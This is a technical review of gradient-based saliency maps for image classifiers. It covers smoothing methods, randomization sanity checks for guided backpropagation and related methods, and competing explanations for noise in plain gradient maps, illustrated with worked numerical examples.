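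They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so that the background carried no information about the class.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixels on the digit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Change in the map after a small change to the input (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

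Noise in the weights makes the maps much more stable but barely improves the other two measures. The faithfulness scores differ by only 0.03 across the four methods, while each has a spread of about 0.15. These results do not establish that smoothing helps because of the decision boundary, since averaging over altered networks would also smooth out fluctuations unrelated to the boundary.

NoiseGrad also explains the average behaviour of a family of networks. This is reasonable if the trained weights are regarded as one of many settings that would fit the data about equally well, but less suitable for explaining a decision by the particular network in use. According to Bykov and colleagues, ten samples are enough for each kind of noise, but FusionGrad combines every altered network with every noisy input, so ten of each require 100 gradients.

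### Samples outside the valid range

Adding noise to a white pixel makes it brighter than white half the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, blame such out-of-range values for the specks that remain in SmoothGrad maps even after many samples. When they applied SmoothGrad with 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, every photograph produced out-of-range values, which made up 12.6% of all noisy pixel values.

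*AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of out-of-range values by giving each pixel its own noise level. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the allowed range, divided by 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.22, a light pixel at 0.9 gets 0.04, and a pure white or black pixel gets no noise. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, this would cut the share of out-of-range values from 16% to 1.4%.

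Added noise does push some pixel values out of the valid range, but Zhou and colleagues define "inherent noise" as the probability of this happening, so lowering it does not prove that out-of-range values caused the specks. AdaptGrad also adds less noise in very bright and very dark areas, which itself changes the map. Even when every pixel value is valid, a photograph with random noise added is unlike anything in the training data.

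### Highlights that move

Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, object to averaging the maps pixel by pixel. They study a network that forecasts the weather over France and find that noise in the input moves the bright areas of the map, so the average smears them out. Max-pooling, for example, can cause this movement, because noise can change which position in a window has the largest value, and the gradient moves to the new position.

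In one study of sensitivity maps for predicted rainfall in the Paris area, noise levels that raised the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre of the map by an average of 10 to 15 km. For forecasts five hours ahead, which the network makes by feeding its own output back in at each step, the shift reached about 115 km.

WassersteinGrad replaces the ordinary average with a barycenter, the map that takes the least total effort to rearrange into each of the noisy maps. The effort depends on how much brightness moves and on the square of the distance it moves. If one noisy map has a single bright pixel at position 2 and another has one at position 6, their ordinary average has half-bright pixels at 2 and 6, while their barycenter has one bright pixel at 4.

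Using the barycenter makes sense if both pixels are displaced versions of the same highlight. But if the network relies on two separate places, the barycenter highlights a position between them that neither map marked. The method also requires positive values, so it takes absolute values first and loses the sign. A second version restores the sign by multiplying the barycenter by the plain gradient.

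Essafouri and colleagues compared the methods on 100 episodes of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies per map. WassersteinGrad took about twice as long as SmoothGrad, but by one measure its maps for one-hour forecasts were 21 times more stable under small changes to the input. The gain in faithfulness was much smaller. For five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with a standard error of about 0.017 for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They tested only one forecasting network, and it is unclear whether highlights move as far in the maps of ordinary image classifiers.

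## Do the cleaner maps still depend on the model and the class?

A map that explains a prediction should change when it is computed for a different class or when an untrained network replaces the trained one. Plain gradient maps usually change. Guided backpropagation maps often change very little, and gradient times input maps keep the outline of the photograph almost regardless of what the network has learned. A clean map may therefore show little more than the photograph.

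### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues start from an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. Every weight is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Each unit applies a filter w to a small patch y of the image, and is active if the sum of w_i y_i is positive. Their proof that guided backpropagation recovers the image works roughly like this:

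1. Split each filter into a part along the direction of the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the unit is active.
2. Average over the active filters. The parts at right angles point every way equally often, so they cancel. The part along the patch is always positive and averages about 0.8c. On average, the active filters therefore point exactly towards the patch.
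3. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, multiplying each by its weight in the class score and dropping those with negative weights. The class weights are unrelated to the filters, so dropping some of them doesn't change the average direction. The sum is approximately a multiple of the patch.
4. The backward pass puts each sum back at the position of its patch. Together, the overlapping patches form the image.

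This argument applies to any class. A different class has different random weights, but the positive ones still add up to the same picture.

The plain gradient also uses only active filters, but it keeps the negative weights. Because the weights average to zero, the patch cancels out and only noise remains. DeconvNet drops the negative weights but includes inactive filters, which point away from the patch, so it also produces noise in this network.

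To see the difference, suppose a two-pixel patch has values (2, 1) and eight filters of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle. The four active filters are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). They add up to (2.4, 1), which is close to the direction of the patch. Class A gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −1. Class B reverses these signs.

| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B |
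|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−0.4, 1) | (0.4, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0) |

The plain gradients are exact opposites, which is correct because whatever raises one score here lowers the other. The guided maps both point roughly towards the patch, with a cosine similarity to it of 0.95 for class A and 0.89 for class B (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). With hundreds of random filters instead of eight, both maps would come close to the patch.

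The recovered image matches the photograph only if all patches are equally strong, because each patch's sum has about the same strength however faint the patch is. The method also needs many filters relative to their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that a small error requires on the order of 1,000 filters when each covers 3 by 3 colour pixels. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, recovered a 64 by 64 image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters recovered its image.

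Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet's map of a tabby cat changed from noise to a recognisable picture. The other two methods behaved as before.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result under weaker assumptions. The weights need not be Gaussian as long as all directions are equally likely, and the result also covers RectGrad and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They also tested depth on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, by applying the guided rule to more and more layers from the top down. The map became steadily more similar to the photograph, and this effect was much stronger with random weights than with trained ones.

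### What happens in trained networks

After training, many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few units and largely disappears from the map. Higher layers remove more of the image, and Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the guided map of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

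A guided map therefore reflects something the network has learned, namely which parts of a photograph get through its convolutional layers, but it could still ignore the class. Nie and colleagues argue that it does ignore the class, because tracing any unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer back to the pixels gives almost the same picture, and a class score only mixes these pictures in different proportions. Their evidence that the pictures are so similar is thin. They show that the weights entering two of these units have similar histograms, but two units can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on completely different features.

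Their direct tests are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. On average, it was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly did.

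In a third test, they kept VGG-16's trained weights up to the start of its last convolutional block and used random weights from there to the output. The guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. When they instead randomized only the first layer, the map became blurry.

These tests are stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient. The plain gradient's maps for two classes also differed greatly in an untrained network, which had learned nothing to explain, because one noisy map differs from another. Critics of the plain gradient would also say that a sharp change in the map between two nearly identical pandas is the flaw they object to.

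### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned the idea into a general test. They randomized the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output to the input, and compared the map at each step with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with or without the signs of the pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch. The last measure compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real maps with pure noise, and all the measures were near 0.

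In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. It had learned no real connection between a digit's shape and its label, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top | Labels shuffled |
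|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but edges remain | Changes substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes until the lower layers | Still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input | Outline remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts SmoothGrad as passing, but notes that its map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise. Adebayo and colleagues suggest why edges survive without training. In a network with one convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but the pattern changes at an edge. Sharp edges in a map are therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.

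Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change at all, even when every layer was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps and confirmed that the original code had a bug. In an erratum, Adebayo and colleagues now say that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. The map from a completely random network still looks very similar to the input image.

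The corrected result agrees with Nie and colleagues' test of partly trained networks. The original paper also included an X-ray of a hand for which the guided maps of a trained and a fully random network looked virtually identical. The bug affected this kind of comparison, so that example is now somewhat doubtful.

### The outline in gradient times input

Gradient times input keeps the outline because pixels with the value 0 stay at 0 in the map, whatever the network.

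Suppose 80% of the pixels in an image of a digit are black, with the value 0, and two networks have unrelated gradients. The absolute values of gradient times input still have a rank correlation of about 0.98 between the networks, because the same black pixels rank last in both maps. If the signs are kept, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive products, and the expected correlation is 0. This is essentially what Adebayo and colleagues found. When they multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the image also dominated the result, especially for images with many zeros.

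The numbers therefore do depend on the network, but displaying only their absolute values hides this. The test gives no reason to reject gradient times input when the signs are used, although the shape of the bright area mostly reflects the photograph.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computed integrated gradients on Inception with and without the final multiplication by the input, while randomizing the network from the top. Omitting the multiplication almost halved the SSIM with the original map, and the maps looked random from the third randomization step. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

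The effect was much weaker for text. In BERT, a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, both versions lost almost all similarity to the original after randomization. Each word's score is a sum of products, one for each of the many numbers that represent the word, so positive and negative products can cancel. These numbers also do not form an outline as pixels do.

Gradient times input can also be modified to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores instead of just one, makes the classes compete for each pixel, and removes pixels that it treats as irrelevant. The paper says only that this "possibly" improves the map. That caution is right, because a map can pass by changing when the network changes, even if the pixels it keeps aren't the ones that mattered.

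### How information from later layers gets lost

Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that replace the ordinary backward pass with their own rules, to see whether guided backpropagation was an isolated case. All except DeepLIFT were largely insensitive to the later layers.

A proof covers rules that pass back only positive credit, such as one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the signal by a table of non-negative numbers. Under fairly mild conditions, a long chain of these multiplications turns every starting signal into the same pattern.

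For example, suppose each layer turns the signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Two classes start from completely different signals:

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

Each layer triples what the two signals have in common and leaves the difference between them unchanged. After three layers, the maps would look nearly identical at full brightness. The last layers, which determine the predicted class, have the least influence on the map.

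The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which still multiplies by negative weights and only drops negative signals at the ReLUs. For this method, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis and on measurements. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two unrelated random signals and sent both back through the network. With nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation, the two signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the early layers. The signals did not converge with DeepLIFT or with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation equivalent to gradient times input.

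They also kept the networks unchanged and varied only the class. For 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

The best evidence about the cause comes from DeepLIFT, which keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets them influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Without negative signals, which may look like clutter, these methods can hardly distinguish one class from another.

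Zheng and colleagues dispute part of this account. They deleted most of the upper layers' weights instead of randomizing them, keeping, for instance, only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The guided maps then lost much of their content, so the methods do respond to some changes in the upper layers. This correction is fair but fairly small, because a map that stays much the same when the weights are randomized, and changes only when nearly all of them are deleted, depends on having many connections rather than on what training did to them.

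Zheng and colleagues also think people misread guided maps as showing how important each pixel is. They think the maps show which information from the image the network uses. This is consistent with the map that kept the bird but not its branches. But the maps can't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", because the maps for the two classes are nearly identical and so don't show which information favoured which class.

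### Objections to the randomization test

Maps can also look alike because the images in the task contain little besides one object. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, but a random network may respond to it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Adebayo and colleagues may have blamed the methods for a similarity caused by the images. ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since most show one centred object.

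They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look at something that a random one would not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For digits, its guided map clearly differed from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's guided map highlighted the object that mattered for its task.
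- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups of classes. The trained network was right about 77% of the time, and its guided map highlighted the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from one without training on this task, highlighted both photographs.

Guided backpropagation passed these tests about as well as the plain gradient did, though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. The results refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the model. They don't conflict with Sixt and colleagues' findings, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks rather than randomizing only the upper layers or comparing maps for two classes in one network. A network that learns to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, and a guided map can reflect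 that change even if it barely depends on the class being explained.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation did badly on the test but beat the plain gradient in tests that blur the highlighted parts of an image, and they offer two reasons for the mismatch.

One is that SSIM rewards noise. Part of its formula is

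(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Noisy gradients share this advantage, so a lower SSIM need not mean a better explanation.

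Their other reason is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the score can't depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

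Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should therefore change only partly.

Zheng and colleagues question whether strong activity explains the stability of guided maps. In the higher layers, sending signals back from only the weakest 10% of active units produced almost the same maps as using the strongest 10%. This finding doesn't affect the points about grass and skip connections.

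Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to reduce the advantage of noise in the test by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the randomized version. The scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad got worse, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. Noise does distort the comparison, but averaging shrank the largest gap between any two methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

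Their second version randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's values increases, meaning how much more evenly the values spread over their range, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. This version also has a flaw, because entropy ignores position. If a map changed from (2, −3, −1) to (−1, 2, −3), every pixel would have a new value but the score would be 0.

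### What passing or failing shows

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanation, but they recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because even random dots pass. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy, and a passing method's exact SSIM is hardly better evidence.

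A failure is more informative, but how much more depends on what changed. If the map stays the same when the upper layers are random, this may be partly because the network still responds to the same areas. That explanation doesn't apply when the network is intact and only the class changes, so Sixt and colleagues' comparison of classes is stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than the randomization test is. If the maps for two classes are practically identical, they cannot explain why one class got a much higher score.

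In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks, although the claim that it simply fails had already been corrected. It would be more accurate to say that its maps depend on the lower layers, and through them on what the network learned to detect, but only weakly on the layers that distinguish between classes.

To settle how well the methods work, researchers would need to know how much a map should change. Binder and colleagues suggest ignoring inputs that the lower layers don't respond to and anything that passes through skip connections, but they concede that both are hard to define in general. Researchers could also cover parts of each photograph before and after randomizing a layer, and record how the effect on the score changes. A faithful map should change about as much as the effects do, and in the same places. Photographs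 with two objects would allow the same comparison between classes, without randomizing any weights.

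## Is the noise in a plain gradient an artefact?

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so the specks in a plain gradient map are not calculation errors. People disagree about what causes them. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that they come from meaningless fluctuations in the slope of the score. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* attributes them to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out. Another possibility is that the network relies on scattered detail, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate.

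### Fluctuations too small to see

The main evidence for fluctuations is Smilkov and colleagues' plot of how much one pixel's derivatives changed under invisible noise, which covers only one photograph and one random direction. The plot doesn't show that the fluctuations are meaningless, because each derivative is the correct slope at its point. The fluctuations would be meaningless if they hardly affected the score, as in the earlier example of x + 0.01 sin(1000x). At x = 0 the slope is 11, so the gradient predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.1. The output actually rises by about 0.095, because the ripple dominates the slope but hardly changes the output. The plot shows slopes but not scores, so it doesn't show whether the ripples in a real network are this small.

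Others have repeated Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture with more confidence. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites them for the claim that abrupt changes in the gradient are often artefacts of the network's piecewise-linear form.

### Grids from pooling and strides

Some of the noise forms a regular grid. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) traces one such grid to convolutions with a stride of 2, which move their filter two pixels at a time. In its example, a 2 by 2 filter has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one of these weights, so the gradient of the summed outputs is −1 at a quarter of the pixels and 1 at the rest.

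Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found similar grids after max-pooling in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The amount of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained network showed the same trend, while a network with average-pooling behaved quite differently. Part of the noise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from training.

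This part of the map is still accurate. In the filter example, raising a pixel with a gradient of −1 does lower the output. The grid shows that a network with such filters responds differently to neighbouring pixels.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail matters. They removed it from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as accurate as those from the full gradient, and better than those from a shuffled gradient or one set to zero.

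How much this proves depends on the changes tested, because changes that are smooth across the image cannot show whether the gradient's fine detail is correct. Suppose smoothing changes the filter's gradient from (1, 1, 1, −1) to 0.5 for every pixel. If all four pixels brighten by 0.1, both versions correctly predict a rise of 0.2. If only the last pixel brightens by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1, but the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.05.

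### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if a chain of active units connects it to the score. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that ordinary networks let irrelevant features activate units at every layer, which gives unimportant pixels a path to the score. They also found that in Inception v4, gradients in irrelevant regions were fairly small in the upper layers, but repeated multiplication made them much larger by the time they reached the pixels.

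Kim and colleagues tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced a 10 by 10 pixel corner of every training image with random values and trained a network on the altered images. The network's accuracy hardly changed. The corner held no information about the class, but the gradient there was clearly not zero.

For a second test, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and blanked out activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. Blanking out the object shrank the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more, so the network depended more on the object. Yet background features seemed to survive from layer to layer about as often as object features did. This is the central claim of their hypothesis, but they judged it by eye and left measuring it to future work.

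The corner test is better evidence that the network is noisy than that the gradient map is wrong. It doesn't establish the conclusion drawn from it, that gradient maps can be "untruthful". The corner is irrelevant to the task, but the network may still respond to it, and the gradient measures that response. If raising a corner pixel changes the score, a map that leaves the corner dark hides a real flaw in the network.

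### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at units that add little to the score. If a is a unit's activation and R the gradient that arrives there, the unit passes on:

R if a × R > τ, otherwise 0.

The threshold τ is a percentile of the products a × R in the layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th percentile, so only the top 2% of units pass anything back. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the result by the input and drops negative values.

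The RectGrad paper explains why it uses the product of activation and gradient with the score a1 + 10a2 − 100a3 + 1000a4 and the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). The unit with the largest activation is a1, which adds only 3 to the score. The unit with the largest gradient is a4, which is inactive. The unit with the largest product is a2, which adds 20. RectGrad discards a3, although it lowers the score by 100, so like DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, the method does not show evidence against a class.

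Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are both special cases of RectGrad, apart from its final steps, which multiply the map by the input and drop negative values. In the small network from the earlier sections, the activations are (1, 1, 0) and the arriving gradients are (2, −1, 1), so the products are (2, −1, 0). With τ = 0, only h1 passes its gradient back, which gives the guided backpropagation map (2, −2, 0). The final steps, with input (2, 1, 0), turn this into (4, 0, 0). Adding a tiny positive constant to every activation before taking the product gives DeconvNet. The inactive unit h3 then also has a positive product, so the map before the final steps is (1, −2, 1).

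Thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles gave nearly identical maps, probably because most of the products are zero. These maps looked like reconstructions of the image, as maps from guided backpropagation do. Above the 80th percentile, the maps became selective. For an image of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds above the 95th percentile left mainly the spots on its wings.

RectGrad put less weight on the background than the other methods did, even when Kim and colleagues trimmed the other maps to be about as sparse. It also put little weight on the random patch in the corner, though DeepLIFT did similarly well. Neither result is strong evidence about the cause of the noise, since a rule that blocks 98% of units will remove most weak signals whatever produced them. The corner patch was also the same in every image, so nothing in training would have made the network insensitive to changes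 there.

Kim and colleagues argued that RectGrad, unlike guided backpropagation, does not partly reconstruct the image, but Zheng and colleagues' proof contradicts this.

### Training networks to have cleaner gradients

How a ReLU network is trained makes a large difference to the noise in its gradient, which suggests that the noise is not an unavoidable result of differentiating the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images sharpened the plain gradient maps, for both handwritten digits and photographs. Using SmoothGrad on a network trained this way gave the most coherent maps, though they again judged this by eye.

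Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for the noise in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Natural images occupy a tiny region of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image can stay within that region, producing another plausible image, or leave it, for example by adding static. They estimated the two kinds of change with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier responded more strongly to changes that left the region than to changes that stayed within it.

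They then trained classifiers with an increasing penalty on large gradients. At first, the penalty reduced the response to unnatural changes while accuracy held up. This makes sense, because a classifier needs to respond to differences between natural images but gains nothing from responding to static. With a much heavier penalty, the response to natural changes also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like natural images at intermediate settings. Adversarial training and training with smoothed predictions produced the same pattern.

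This is good evidence that many of the specks show real sensitivities that the network could do without. But ordinary networks filter out some irrelevant features. When Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits, the ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

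Another approach is to round off the corner of the ReLU with a function called Softplus,

Softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs with Softplus and max-pooling with a smoother alternative. The resulting maps scored better on infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the changes in the output when the input changes.

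Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, change only the backward pass, so that a unit close to switching on or off passes back part of its gradient. Their method did better than the plain gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks. This gives some support to the idea that abrupt switching causes the noise. The evidence is limited because, in one of the three networks, a transformer, the method also leaves out parts of the derivative unrelated to ReLUs.

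### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after an attacker has changed them slightly to cause errors. The attacker can usually change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The resulting networks have unusually clean gradient maps. According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing explanation is that these networks learn features closer to the ones people see.

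Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a more mechanical reason. If an attacker can change each input by only a small amount, they lower the score most by moving every input against the sign of its gradient. In the small network, where the gradient is (2, −3, −1), changing each input by 0.01 in this way lowers the score by 0.01 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.06. Defending against this attacker therefore means keeping the sum of the absolute gradients small.

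A penalty on that sum favours maps with many zeros. Suppose a linear model must give a score of 1 from two pixels with the values 1 and 0.9. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are (1, 0), so the second pixel has no effect on the score. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives weights of about (0.55, 0.50), which use both pixels.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the number of units grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that, among the most accurate classifiers possible, minimises the average absolute gradient plus a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the usual form.

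Lunk and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this argument. Adversarial training made the gradients sparser even with small attack budgets, which barely affected accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) had also found that weak adversarial training was enough to produce interpretable gradients. When Lunk and colleagues limited the overall length of the attacker's change instead of the change per pixel, one standard measure of sparsity did not rise. This also fits the argument, because defending against that attacker means keeping the length of the gradient small, which does not favour zeros.

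A sparse map from an adversarially trained network may thus accurately depict a network that training has made sparse. It doesn't show that the specks in an ordinary network's map were artefacts.

### Adding feature-map smoothing

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's feature maps. The blurred maps pass through a small learned layer, and the network adds the result to the original feature maps so that it can still use fine detail. They compared the three kinds of network on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 of the clothing and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5, without knowing which network each map came from.

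| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet subset | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity of the gradient, CIFAR-10 (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to the output, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
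| "Provides sufficient information" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps more stable when they added noise to the image. But the logits also moved little, and relative to that movement the maps changed more than an ordinary network's did. Smoothing reduced this problem but did not remove it. By this relative measure, the ordinary network's plain gradient was still the most stable on all three datasets.

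The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but the networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Their trust was partly justified, because those networks resisted attacks far better, with 54% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 compared with 5%. Still, the way a network is trained can make its map look more convincing even when the network makes more mistakes.

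### The cost of a simpler map

Smoothing the map without changing the network has a different drawback. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a smoothed map often describes a smoother substitute for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the substitute, summed over the data. For the small network at (2, 1, 0), the plain gradient is (2, −3, −1) and the earlier SmoothGrad result is (1.44, −2.28, −0.68), so this input adds 0.56² + 0.72² + 0.32² = 0.93 to the gap.

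For most methods nobody can write down the substitute, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a stand-in. They compute each map's expected frequency, which is higher when brightness varies over shorter distances, and record how far it departs from that of the plain gradient. These are their results for two versions of a network trained on the ImageNet subset:

| Network and method | Expected frequency | Departure from the plain gradient |
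|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU, guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Softplus, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The Softplus network's plain gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it describes the network that makes the predictions. This is a good reason to choose smoother activations before training, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

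The stand-in is also a weak measure of faithfulness. A map's mirror image has the same expected frequency as the original, so its departure is zero even though every highlight is in the wrong place. The plain gradient scores perfectly by definition, so the measure cannot be used to judge whether the gradient's noise matters.

Herdt and colleagues removed the grid pattern by averaging the gradients over four slightly shifted positions at most of the layers that shrink the image. They also built the substitute network whose ordinary gradients are these averages. Its ImageNet accuracy was 53.25% in the 34-layer version, down from 73.29% for the original, and 73.00% in the 50-layer version, down from 76.15%. The cleaner maps for the 34-layer network therefore came from a much less accurate classifier.

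Herdt and colleagues also trained replacement layers to imitate the original ones without producing a grid. The 34-layer version of this substitute reached 73.12% accuracy, almost the same as the original. But across the ImageNet networks, the substitute's hidden-layer maps scored 11.8% worse on a test that deletes the highlighted areas. They suggest that, despite the similar accuracy, the original may rely on fewer pixels, while the substitute spreads its reliance more evenly.

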